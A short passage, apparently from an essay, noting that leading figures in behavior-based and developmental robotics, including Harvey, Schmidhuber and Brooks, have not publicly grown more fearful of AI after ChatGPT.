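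No prominent figure in behavior-based or developmental robotics seems to have made a similar public change. Harvey still saw no motives in machines in 2024, and Schmidhuber still offers the reassurances he gave before ChatGPT. Brooks no longer thinks fluent language requires grounding, a claim that helped support his 2014 argument, but he has not expressed any new fear of AI as a result.
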